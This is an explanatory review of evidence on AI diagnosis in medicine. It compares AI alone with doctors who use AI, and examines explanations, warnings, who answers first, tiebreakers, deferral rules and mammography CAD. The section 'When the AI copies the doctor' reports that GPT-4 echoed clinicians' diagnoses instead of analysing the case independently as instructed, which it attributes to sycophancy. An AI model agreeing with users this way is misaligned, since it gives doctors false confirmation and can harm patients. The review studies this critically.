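The model's lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available, and was only 3 points over the first physician at admission. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. Brodeur and colleagues similarly note that emergency doctors often focus on what to do immediately and where to send the patient rather than on the exact diagnosis.

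In the study, o1 scored 89% on written management cases, compared with 41% for physicians who had used GPT-4 in an earlier trial. No physician in the study used o1, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. The physicians therefore almost matched the AI they were using, and most of the 48-point gap is between the two models.

### The argument for leaving the doctor out

In August 2026, *JAMA* published an opinion essay called *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* In it, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI alone will probably do better than doctors using AI at five "cognitive" tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.

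They argue that generative AI already equals or outperforms physicians at these tasks, and they cite Vaccaro's 2024 review as evidence that once AI is consistently better than people, adding a person makes the result worse. Medical Economics reports that they also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. They expect the gap to grow, because AI is improving and doctors who rely on it may lose some of their skill. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some, and maybe many, medical workflows by 2030.

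In an interview for *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel said that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it can introduce errors of their own. In 10,000 cases, that AI would make 10 mistakes. A doctor who corrected all 10 but wrongly overruled more than 10 of the 9,990 correct answers, or about one in a thousand, would make the results less accurate than the AI's alone.

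According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay makes an exception for radiology, arguing that AI and radiologists work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. This fits the condition for beating the AI alone, since a doctor who is as good as the AI can avoid many of its errors. If AI becomes clearly better than radiologists at reading a type of scan, the essay's general argument would apply to them too.

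Two of the authors could profit if their argument prevails. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that uses AI. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These interests are a reason to check which studies the authors chose, but they don't affect the arithmetic or the results from Vaccaro and colleagues, who declared no competing interests.

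A weakness of this argument is that it treats all errors as equally important. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes, even when the AI alone would be more accurate on average. In the 100-case example, the doctor avoids 6 AI errors and rejects 7.5 correct answers, so including the doctor is worthwhile if each avoided error matters more than 1.25 times as much as each rejected correct answer. The ratio would have to be above 4.6 with a 95% accurate AI, and above about 25 with a 99% accurate one.

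Doctors using AI can also do worse than the AI alone when errors are weighted by how bad they are. British screening readers who overruled Google's AI dismissed far more false alarms than cancers, but for anyone who considers a missed cancer more than 25 times as bad as a false alarm, accepting every flag would have been better.

### Replies from the American Medical Association and UCSF

The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the idea that doctors could be left out. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that physicians must stay in the loop, and questioned whether performing a diagnostic test amounts to practicing medicine. The same week, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society released a framework that says physicians will remain responsible for human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology. Whyte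 conceded that Emanuel may be right about the tasks, according to The Medical Republic, but insisted that "medicine is not a collection of tasks".

This reply is mostly about the role of doctors, so it doesn't contradict the evidence on diagnostic accuracy. A patient could want a doctor to explain a diagnosis and discuss treatment without wanting the doctor to overrule a more accurate AI. The AMA also represents physicians, who have a stake in the outcome.

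Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), challenges the evidence for autonomous AI more directly in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that research on healthcare quality has repeatedly shown that doing better on a measurable step, such as following a guideline, doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Most of the cited studies measure such steps, often with simulated patients. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI system improved documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed.

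Ranji's point applies to doctors with AI as well as to AI alone, because the case for either is weaker if better diagnosis doesn't lead to better health. The Kenyan trial tested a tool that supported clinicians' decisions, so it casts doubt on the benefits of assistance but doesn't show how patients would have fared with the AI in charge.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The AI's score may exaggerate even its diagnostic ability, because researchers often test it under easier conditions than a doctor faces at work. They may write and refine its instructions in advance, as Goh and colleagues did in the trial where GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who used it. They may also give it a case that a clinician has already investigated and written up, with the irrelevant details removed. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that many tests rely on clinicians to "clean up" cases, which may overstate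 how well AI would do with messier information.

Poor prompting can't fully explain doctors' lower scores. In the kidney trial, clinicians received GPT-5's suggestion without having to write a prompt, and they still scored about 20 points lower than GPT-5. The pathologists using PulmoFoundation didn't have to write prompts either.

Memorization doesn't seem to explain o1-preview's success on published cases. Brodeur and colleagues tested it on 143 of them, some of which appeared after its training data ended. It listed the right diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

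*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists several newer studies that come closer to making the AI gather its own facts. Tu and colleagues (2025) had the AI system AMIE and primary care physicians use text chat to interview actors playing patients. Saab and colleagues (2026) added skin images, heart tracings and clinical documents. Ferber and colleagues (2026) built a simulated emergency department from old hospital records, in which the AI had to request examinations and tests.

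| Study | AI | Measure | Physicians | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | AMIE | Right diagnosis listed first | 66% | 78% |
| Saab and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Right diagnosis in top three | 68% | 80% |
| Ferber and colleagues | GPT-4o and o1-preview | Correct diagnosis | 78.1% | 87.8% |

The AI was ahead in all three, so its advantage doesn't depend on someone else having collected the facts. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because text chat was unfamiliar to the physicians and kept them from examining the patient or noticing how they looked and sounded. Also, in Ferber's simulation, software generated the patients' side of the conversation from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they have worked out much of the case.

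The complaint about tidy vignettes applies less to the emergency department study by Brodeur and colleagues, which used real records as they stood at the time, although clinicians had still examined the patients and decided what to write down. The results help make sense of Rao's finding that language models do much worse at listing possible diagnoses than at naming the final one, which HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) also reports. The o1 model did worse when it had less information, but the physicians' scores fell further.

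Some of the comparisons handicapped the doctors. According to Medical Economics, the *JAMA* essay compares OpenAI's o3, which ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of complex cases, with 20 physicians who did so in 15.9%. Unassisted physicians in McDuff's study also scored 15.9%, but they reached 24.3% when they could search, which is still far below o3's 60%. In another study the essay cites, Microsoft's diagnostic system was right about four times as often as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, all of which doctors can use at work.

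Someone also has to take over when an AI working alone can't answer. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of virtual urgent care visits in which the AI was not confident enough to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, even though the researchers had chosen simple complaints. A fair score for the AI alone should include what happened to those patients.

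The largest gap in the evidence is that the more realistic studies didn't test doctors using AI. Of the eight studies listed in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, only three measured doctors with AI, and all three used curated written cases. The other five, including those with patient actors and real emergency records, compared the AI only with doctors working without it. They suggest that AI can do well outside curated written cases, but they can't show whether a doctor using the same AI would have done better or worse.

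## Whether explanations, warnings and a different division of work help

Researchers have tried to help doctors accept more of an AI's correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones by adding explanations or warnings, or by changing how doctors and the AI divide the work.

### Better judgement or more persuasion

An explanation can raise accuracy simply by making the AI more persuasive. If the AI is usually right, doctors who accept more of its answers will do better on average, even if they are no better at spotting its mistakes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two effects with signal detection theory. They take the cases where a person and an AI disagree at first and count how often the person switches when the AI is right (the hit rate) and when it is wrong (the false alarm rate). Two numbers then describe the person:

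discrimination = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

response bias = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone with a discrimination of 0 follows right and wrong advice equally often. Someone with a positive response bias usually rejects advice.

Across ten datasets, four of them medical, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a discrimination of 0.43 and a response bias of 0.63, which means people were reluctant to switch and not very good at choosing when to.

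Suppose an explanation raised the two rates to 60% and 43%. Discrimination would still be 0.43, so the explanation would only have made people more willing to switch. In the earlier 100-case example, where only the AI was right in 15 cases and only the doctor in 10, this would raise the doctor's score from 83.1 to 84.7. If only the AI were right in 10 cases and only the doctor in 15, it would lower the score by almost a point.

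### Explanations on chest X-rays

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes an experiment by Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues with 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI called ChestAId, which was right 75% of the time. Some physicians saw a *local* explanation, a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a *global* explanation, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison.

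| AI advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with a comparison X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes made correct advice more useful but didn't help physicians reject wrong advice. The small difference when the advice was wrong could be due to chance. Physicians agreed with the AI more quickly when they saw a box, whether or not the AI was right. This may be because a box is faster to check than a second X-ray, but if physicians had been checking more effectively, they should have caught more of the AI's mistakes.

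Even so, the boxes were better overall. With advice that is right 75% of the time, the figures in the table average 75.5% for boxes and 70.5% for comparison X-rays. The experiment can't show whether either was better than no explanation, because every physician saw one or the other.

The effect of the boxes also depended on the confidence ChestAId displayed. When its advice was right, radiologists did better with boxes only if the stated confidence was low (65% to 79%), while the other physicians did better with them only if it was high (80% to 94%). The researchers drew tighter boxes for the high-confidence advice, so either the percentage or the precision of the box could explain the difference.

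*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024) compared radiologists with and without explanations as they looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without them (difference 4.7 points, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms, with an implied specificity of about 77% with explanations and 68% without them. If many of those false alarms were the AI's, the explanations helped radiologists reject wrong advice, but some may have been the radiologists' own.

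Results from dermatology are less encouraging. Berger and colleagues reanalyzed a study in which clinicians diagnosed each skin lesion three times, first unaided, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with the AI's explanation as well. Clinicians did no better with the explanation than with the diagnosis alone, even though they were by then looking at each lesion for the third time.

Much of the other research can't settle the question. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) tested only correct advice, so physicians had no mistakes to reject. Other studies measure whether doctors trust the AI more. A 2024 review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found a positive link between explanations and trust in four of seven medical imaging studies, but more trust is useful only if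 it is warranted. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a biased model misled clinicians even when its explanations revealed the bias.

### Explanations from a language model

A language model can explain its reasoning, which might make a mistake easier to find. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case.

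The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, which is now several generations old. The last column shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when both its diagnosis and its explanation were wrong.

| Output from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% CI) | Matched GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
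|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked, with short reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning produced the largest gain, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it helped radiologists judge whether GPT-4 was right. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated GPT-4's mistakes less often than those who saw the ranked list, but just as often as those who saw little or no explanation.

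Errors in the reasoning did not deter radiologists either. When GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis with a faulty explanation, they matched it 94.0% of the time in the step-by-step group and 81.2% in the group with little or no explanation. They may have recognized the diagnosis as right despite the errors or not noticed them.

Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was also more accurate when asked to reason step by step. It got 16 of 20 cases right, compared with 15 for the plain diagnosis and 13 for the first choice on the ranked list. One extra correct case in 20 could raise radiologists' accuracy by at most 5 points. The step-by-step group was 7.2 points more accurate than the plain-diagnosis group, but the confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the better advice could account for most or all of the true difference.

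Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways of removing this advantage. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnoses and explanations were right, the step-by-step group was still more accurate. When they kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning was no longer statistically significant. This second analysis left out many of the cases where the formats could have made a difference, so it doesn't show that the formats are equally good.

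The ranked list may have made it harder to think of other possibilities. Spitzer and colleagues cite research showing that people who see a list of options tend to overlook what is missing from it. However, the 80% figure comes from only the seven cases in which GPT-4's first choice was wrong, and these weren't all the same cases it got wrong in the other formats. Radiologists may have made some of the same mistakes without its help.

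### A traffic light for chatbot advice

Software could warn doctors which answers to doubt, rather than leaving them to find the mistakes in an explanation. Qazi and colleagues had shown in an earlier trial that flawed advice lowered physicians' scores. They then tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. All 72 physicians had been trained to use AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult prepared recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of these recommendations.

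The control group saw only the recommendations. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a percentage rating with a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The ratings came from other AI output. According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the color:

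- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models gave 100%.

For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 90%, ratings of 100, 95 and 45 would average 80 and turn the light red. Ratings of 100, 100 and 75 would average 92 and turn it orange, even if the model that gave 75 had found a real mistake.

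A wrong rating can do harm, because a green light on flawed advice gives the doctor a second reason to believe it and a red light on good advice may lead the doctor to reject it. The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so it includes any such harm but doesn't show how much there was. It also combines the effects of the light and the accuracy figure. The light could help doctors tell good advice from bad, whereas the figure alone could only make them more or less skeptical of all the advice.

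If the entire gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on each. In the earlier trial, flawed advice had lowered physicians' scores by 14 points on average. The warning may therefore have prevented roughly half of the harm, although the two trials used different models and physicians.

The models may be worse at catching real mistakes than planted ones. The researchers planted errors by altering ChatGPT's recommendations, so GPT-5.1 was checking errors it hadn't made. In ordinary use it would be rating its own answers and might well miss its own mistakes. The other two models could share some of those mistakes if they were trained on similar text.

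Warnings also become less reliable when the advice is usually right. Suppose the warning light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. The table shows what would happen with 1,000 recommendations.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Red lights on wrong advice | Red lights on right advice | Red lights that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the trial | 400 | 50 | 89% |
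| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |

With the better chatbot, most red lights would be false alarms. Doctors may also ignore good warnings. In the 2026 trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, clinicians fully followed the AI's advice in only 19.5% of 1,000 red alerts, although an expert panel judged 91.8% of the outputs to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.

### Whether the doctor or the AI answers first

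A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may stop looking for alternatives, while one who has already chosen a diagnosis may be reluctant to change it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US clinicians, nearly all of them internal medicine specialists. The trial used the same written cases and 19-point scoring system as the trial by Goh and colleagues, which had found no clear benefit from GPT-4.

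This time the researchers gave GPT-4 long instructions to analyze the case independently, then compare its analysis with the clinician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticize each diagnosis. One group of 27 clinicians saw GPT-4's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered with conventional resources, then pasted the case and their responses into the chatbot and could revise their answers.

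| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians with GPT-4 as second opinion | 82% |
| Clinicians with GPT-4 as first opinion | 85% |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for GPT-4 alone, which appears to be the median of 89.5% rounded up.)

Clinicians scored higher with GPT-4 than with conventional resources, by 6.8 points when they used it as a second opinion (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 9.6) and 9.9 points when they used it as a first opinion (4.7 to 15). The 3-point difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians who saw GPT-4's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (1.1 to 16). These parts matter most to the patient but account for only 4 of the 19 points available.

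Consulting the AI after assessing a case themselves didn't always help clinicians. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted GPT-4 and fell in 12.

Neither group scored significantly below GPT-4 alone. This is weak evidence that they matched it, because the score for GPT-4 alone is based on only 30 answers. But the gap between the doctors and GPT-4 was much smaller than in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

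Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to how they tailored GPT-4 for collaboration, since GPT-4 alone had scored about the same in both trials. That is plausible, but the clinicians in the two trials also differed. The 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, notes that 8% of its clinicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. Those in the later trial also watched a demonstration of how to paste in the whole case.

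The 75% baseline may be too low as well. It comes from the first answers of the second-opinion group, who may have put in less effort because they knew they could revise those answers with AI. Both gains would then be overstated.

### When the AI copies the doctor

A problem with the AI appeared in the second-opinion group. GPT-4 was told to analyze the case before considering the clinician's answers, but it received both in the same message. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether it had followed the instructions.

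In 48% of the second-opinion cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses. When GPT-4 had not seen a clinician's answers, its list included all three of a clinician's diagnoses for the same case only 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

Language models often agree with their users, because developers train them partly on human ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly. When a doctor asks one for a second opinion, its agreement is therefore almost no evidence that the doctor is right. A doctor who suspects pneumonia and sees it on the AI's list may become more confident, even though the AI may have listed it only because the doctor had suggested it. Repeating the doctor's diagnoses also leaves less room for new ones. GPT-4 was supposed to give five diagnoses, so if three were the doctor's, only two could be new.

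A hospital could avoid this by sending the AI the case without the doctor's answers and saving its analysis before comparing it with those answers. The doctor could still answer first. Stronger wording in the instructions might not be enough, since they already included the phrase "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input".

### Separate answers and a tiebreaker

Berger and colleagues propose keeping the doctor's judgement and the AI's completely separate. Their method, the *hybrid confirmation tree*, works as follows for a yes-or-no question:

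1. A doctor judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case without the doctor's answer.
3. If the two answers agree, that answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second doctor judges the case without AI, and that answer is final.

No doctor has to decide whether to trust the AI, but at least one doctor has independently chosen every final answer.

Berger and colleagues tested the method on data from existing experiments in which people had judged cases both with and without AI advice. They combined the AI's answer with the unassisted answers of every possible pair of people, then compared the accuracy of the combined answers with that of people who had received AI advice. The table covers the four medical datasets, and its last column gives the number of extra readings per extra right answer.

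| Readers and task | Gain over AI advice, in points (95% interval) | Cases needing a second doctor | Extra readings per extra right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists, melanoma or harmless mole | 3.3 (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% | 10 |
| Dermatologists, skin lesions that may need a biopsy | 4.7 (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% | 7 |
| Expert endoscopists, growths in the bowel | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% | 9 |
| Non-expert endoscopists, growths in the bowel | 1.1 (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% | 22 |

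The endoscopy data come from the study by Reverberi and colleagues, in which doctors had already used AI advice well. Separate judgements still did slightly better, although for the non-experts the gain is uncertain and each extra correct answer required 22 more readings.

The tree does better because a second doctor often reaches the AI's correct answer independently. Across all ten datasets, the tiebreaker agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, while people who received its advice switched to its answer in 34%. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so a second doctor may make the same mistake.

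In the 100-case example, the doctor and AI agree in 75 cases and are right in 70 of them. At these rates, the tiebreaker correctly diagnoses 10.7 of the 15 cases where only the AI was right and 4.7 of the 10 where only the first doctor was right, bringing the total to 85.4 correct answers. A doctor who received advice and switched at the rates that Berger and colleagues found would score 83.1, and the AI alone scores 85. The tree therefore narrowly beats both, but it requires 25 extra readings.

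The tree depends more on the AI's accuracy than advice does. Over the ten datasets, it was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those differences held, advice would be better with an AI that was wrong more than about 47% of the time. Few hospitals would buy an AI with that error rate, but one that is accurate overall could still be wrong that often about one kind of patient.

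The tiebreaker's skill matters too. Berger and colleagues grouped people by their unassisted accuracy. Compared with getting AI advice, a weak first reader did 17 points better in a tree with a strong tiebreaker and 1 point worse in a tree with a weak one. They suggest saving senior doctors for the disagreements. But they ranked people using the same unassisted answers they then fed into the tree, so luck probably exaggerated the benefit of a strong tiebreaker.

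The tree also used more human time in this comparison, since only one person judged each case with AI advice. A hospital that could afford the extra readings might use them differently, for example by asking a second doctor, also using AI, to review the disagreements.

Nobody in these experiments worked in a tree, with a tiebreaker settling disagreements between a first reader and the AI. First readers might be less careful if they knew an AI was checking them, and tiebreakers might read differently if they knew every case they saw was disputed. In breast screening, the ScreenTrustCAD panel treated the AI's flags differently from a radiologist's. A tiebreaker who didn't know who had raised a flag couldn't do that, so hiding the source of the disagreement could still be useful there.

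The method is harder to use when there are many possible diagnoses. If the first doctor suspects pneumonia, the AI suggests heart failure and the second doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung, there is no majority.

### Giving the doctor and the AI different jobs

Two answers can't conflict if the doctor and the AI aren't answering the same question. Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this kind of separation for radiology in a 2025 commentary. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*, they describe three arrangements:

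- **AI first:** the AI does the early work, such as collecting relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Divided cases:** the AI handles some scans, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest.

Rajpurkar expects hospitals to switch between these arrangements, for example by using the AI-first one for chest X-rays on a trauma center's night shift and the doctor-first one when teaching residents. He is a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, so he has a commercial interest in how radiologists use such software.

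The commentary proposes these arrangements but doesn't test them. The first two could avoid some of the problems with advice, because the radiologist doesn't have to weigh a competing diagnosis. But the AI can still cause a wrong diagnosis. If its summary of the records leaves out a previous cancer, the radiologist may dismiss a new shadow as harmless. If it drafts a report with a mistake and the radiologist doesn't read the draft closely, the mistake may reach the treating doctor. A missing fact may be harder to notice than a wrong diagnosis, because nothing on the screen conflicts with the scan.

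The third arrangement resembles the calculation by Agarwal and colleagues, in which most cases went to either the AI or a radiologist and very few went to both. A hospital using this arrangement needs a rule for deciding where each case goes.

### Learning when to defer

A *deferral system* learns such a rule from past cases. In its simplest form, developers collect cases with a known diagnosis, along with the AI's score for each case and the answers of doctors who worked without AI. They sort the cases by score and check whether the AI or the doctors were more accurate in each range. The table gives an invented example.

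| AI's score for disease | Share of cases | AI's accuracy | Doctors' accuracy | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 99% | 96% | AI |
| Middling | 20% | 70% | 82% | Doctor |
| High | 10% | 92% | 90% | AI |
| **All cases** | **100%** | **92.5%** | **92.6%** | **94.9% with deferral** |

The AI and the doctors are almost equally accurate overall, but dividing the cases between them raises accuracy by more than 2 points and leaves the doctors with a fifth of the work.

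Developers can also train the AI to compensate for doctors' weaknesses. An AI trained only for overall accuracy may do best on easy cases that doctors would also get right. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 system by Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar for finding breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Its developers used data on pathologists' performance to train the model to do best on the cases pathologists found hardest, and to learn when to request a human judgement. Such a model could be less accurate on its own than a conventional one but still give better results when used with pathologists.

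A rule can reduce the total number of errors while increasing the more harmful ones. In the example, the AI would wrongly clear seven patients with disease for every 1,000 cases, and no doctor would look at them. Doctors would make 28 mistakes on the same low-score cases, but if most were false alarms, a hospital might prefer those to seven missed diagnoses. The rule should therefore account for the harm done by each kind of error.

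Deferral also fails when the AI is confidently wrong, because those cases are not passed to a doctor. A doctor who receives AI advice on every case has some chance of noticing the error. To find such errors, a hospital could also send doctors a random sample of the cases the AI handles alone. In the example, the AI misses seven diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Checking 5% of the low-score cases would add 35 readings per 1,000 patients and would include, on average, one missed diagnosis for about every 3,000 patients.

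The rule can also become outdated. A software update may change what a score of 20% means, and a new scanner may change which images are difficult for the AI. Developers would then need new cases that doctors have read without AI, and these will be harder to find in hospitals where doctors use it routinely.

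## What changes in doctors' decisions during routine care

Most of the experiments described so far used stored images or written cases. In a clinic, disease is usually rarer, doctors are busier, and they can often examine the patient. These differences could make AI either more or less helpful than it was in the experiments. One kind of software for radiologists did well in early reader studies but was disappointing in everyday use.

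### The disappointment of early mammography software

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software, such as ImageChecker, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. The FDA approved it in 1998, but radiologists used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001 (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*). Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

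A 2003 study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, gave some reason for optimism. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD, including 31 cancers found after a radiologist had called the mammogram normal. The readers recalled 42.1% of these cancers with CAD and 32.2% without it, but CAD also raised the share of women without cancer whom they recalled from 16.9% to 23.9%.

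In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, taken in everyday practice at 43 US centers between 1998 and 2002. Seven centers introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time, so the researchers could compare results before and after, with the other 36 centers as controls.

Lehman's team later compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD between 2003 and 2009 to 129,807 that they read without it. Of the 271 radiologists, 107 worked both ways, so the researchers could also compare each of these radiologists' readings with and without CAD.

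| Comparison | Sensitivity, without → with CAD | Specificity, without → with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 reader study | 32.2% → 42.1% | 83.1% → 76.1% |
| Fenton and colleagues, seven centers | 80% → 84% | 90.2% → 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 87.3% → 85.3% | 91.4% → 91.6% |
| Lehman and colleagues, the 107 who worked both ways | 89.6% → 83.3% | 89.6% → 90.7% |

Fenton's study found more false alarms with CAD, as the reader study had, but did not clearly show the same increase in cancers detected. Recalls rose by 32% and biopsies by 20%, according to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms hardly changed (4.15 before CAD and 4.20 after), and the rise in sensitivity could be due to chance. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to 156 false recalls for each additional cancer found, but this assumes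 that CAD found additional cancers.

According to *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* (Ridley, 2007), defenders of CAD objected that the radiologists using it were less experienced and still learning. Fenton replied that the seven centers had used the software for an average of 18 months. Leaving out the first three months made no real difference, and the effects didn't fade with time. Lehman and colleagues also found no benefit after they excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD.

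In both studies, radiologists using CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. The rate rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms in Fenton's study, and in Lehman's it was 1.2 with CAD and 0.9 without it. Defenders of CAD counted this as a success because many of these growths become invasive. Fenton replied that others may grow too slowly to ever cause harm.

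Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97), which suggests that CAD caused harm. But these radiologists typically used CAD for 93% of their mammograms, so the estimate for mammograms read without it depends on relatively few cancers. They may also have used CAD more often for difficult mammograms. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result.

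Some of the evidence from practice was positive. A study by Gromet found that computer-aided detection (CAD) raised the sensitivity of a single reader with only a small increase in recalls, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. A randomized trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), compared one reader using CAD with two readers. It tested whether CAD can replace a second radiologist, but didn't measure how much CAD improves the accuracy of a radiologist reading alone.

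### Why the early promise faded

The reader study used cancers that radiologists had previously missed, so CAD had many errors to correct. In ordinary screening, radiologists find most detectable cancers without help. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most optimistic estimate, it would reveal about one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

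CAD could also do harm by leaving a cancer unmarked. Carl D'Orsi, one of Fenton's co-authors, told Ridley that radiologists should not drop a suspicion because CAD hadn't marked it. Alberdi's readers may have done that, since they did badly on cancers that ImageChecker left unmarked.

Current software raises far fewer alarms. In the 2003 study, CAD marked something in 73 of the 89 cases without cancer. In ScreenTrustCAD, only 3.4% of the women screened were flagged by Lunit's software but not by either radiologist. Many current systems also give a score that shows the radiologist how strong the suspicion is.

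These differences mean the CAD results can't predict how current AI will perform. But the experienced readers in Taib's study still missed more cancers when Lunit's software failed to mark them, so better software has not removed that danger.

### How rare disease changes the value of an alert

The earlier prevalence examples used a test with 80% specificity, but even with an AI that has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, most of the flags in screening will be false alarms. The table compares the AI's flags in an enriched reader study with those in a screening program.

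| | Reader study | Screening program |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 10,000 |
| Women with cancer | 250 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 225 | 45 |
| False flags | 12.5 | 497.5 |
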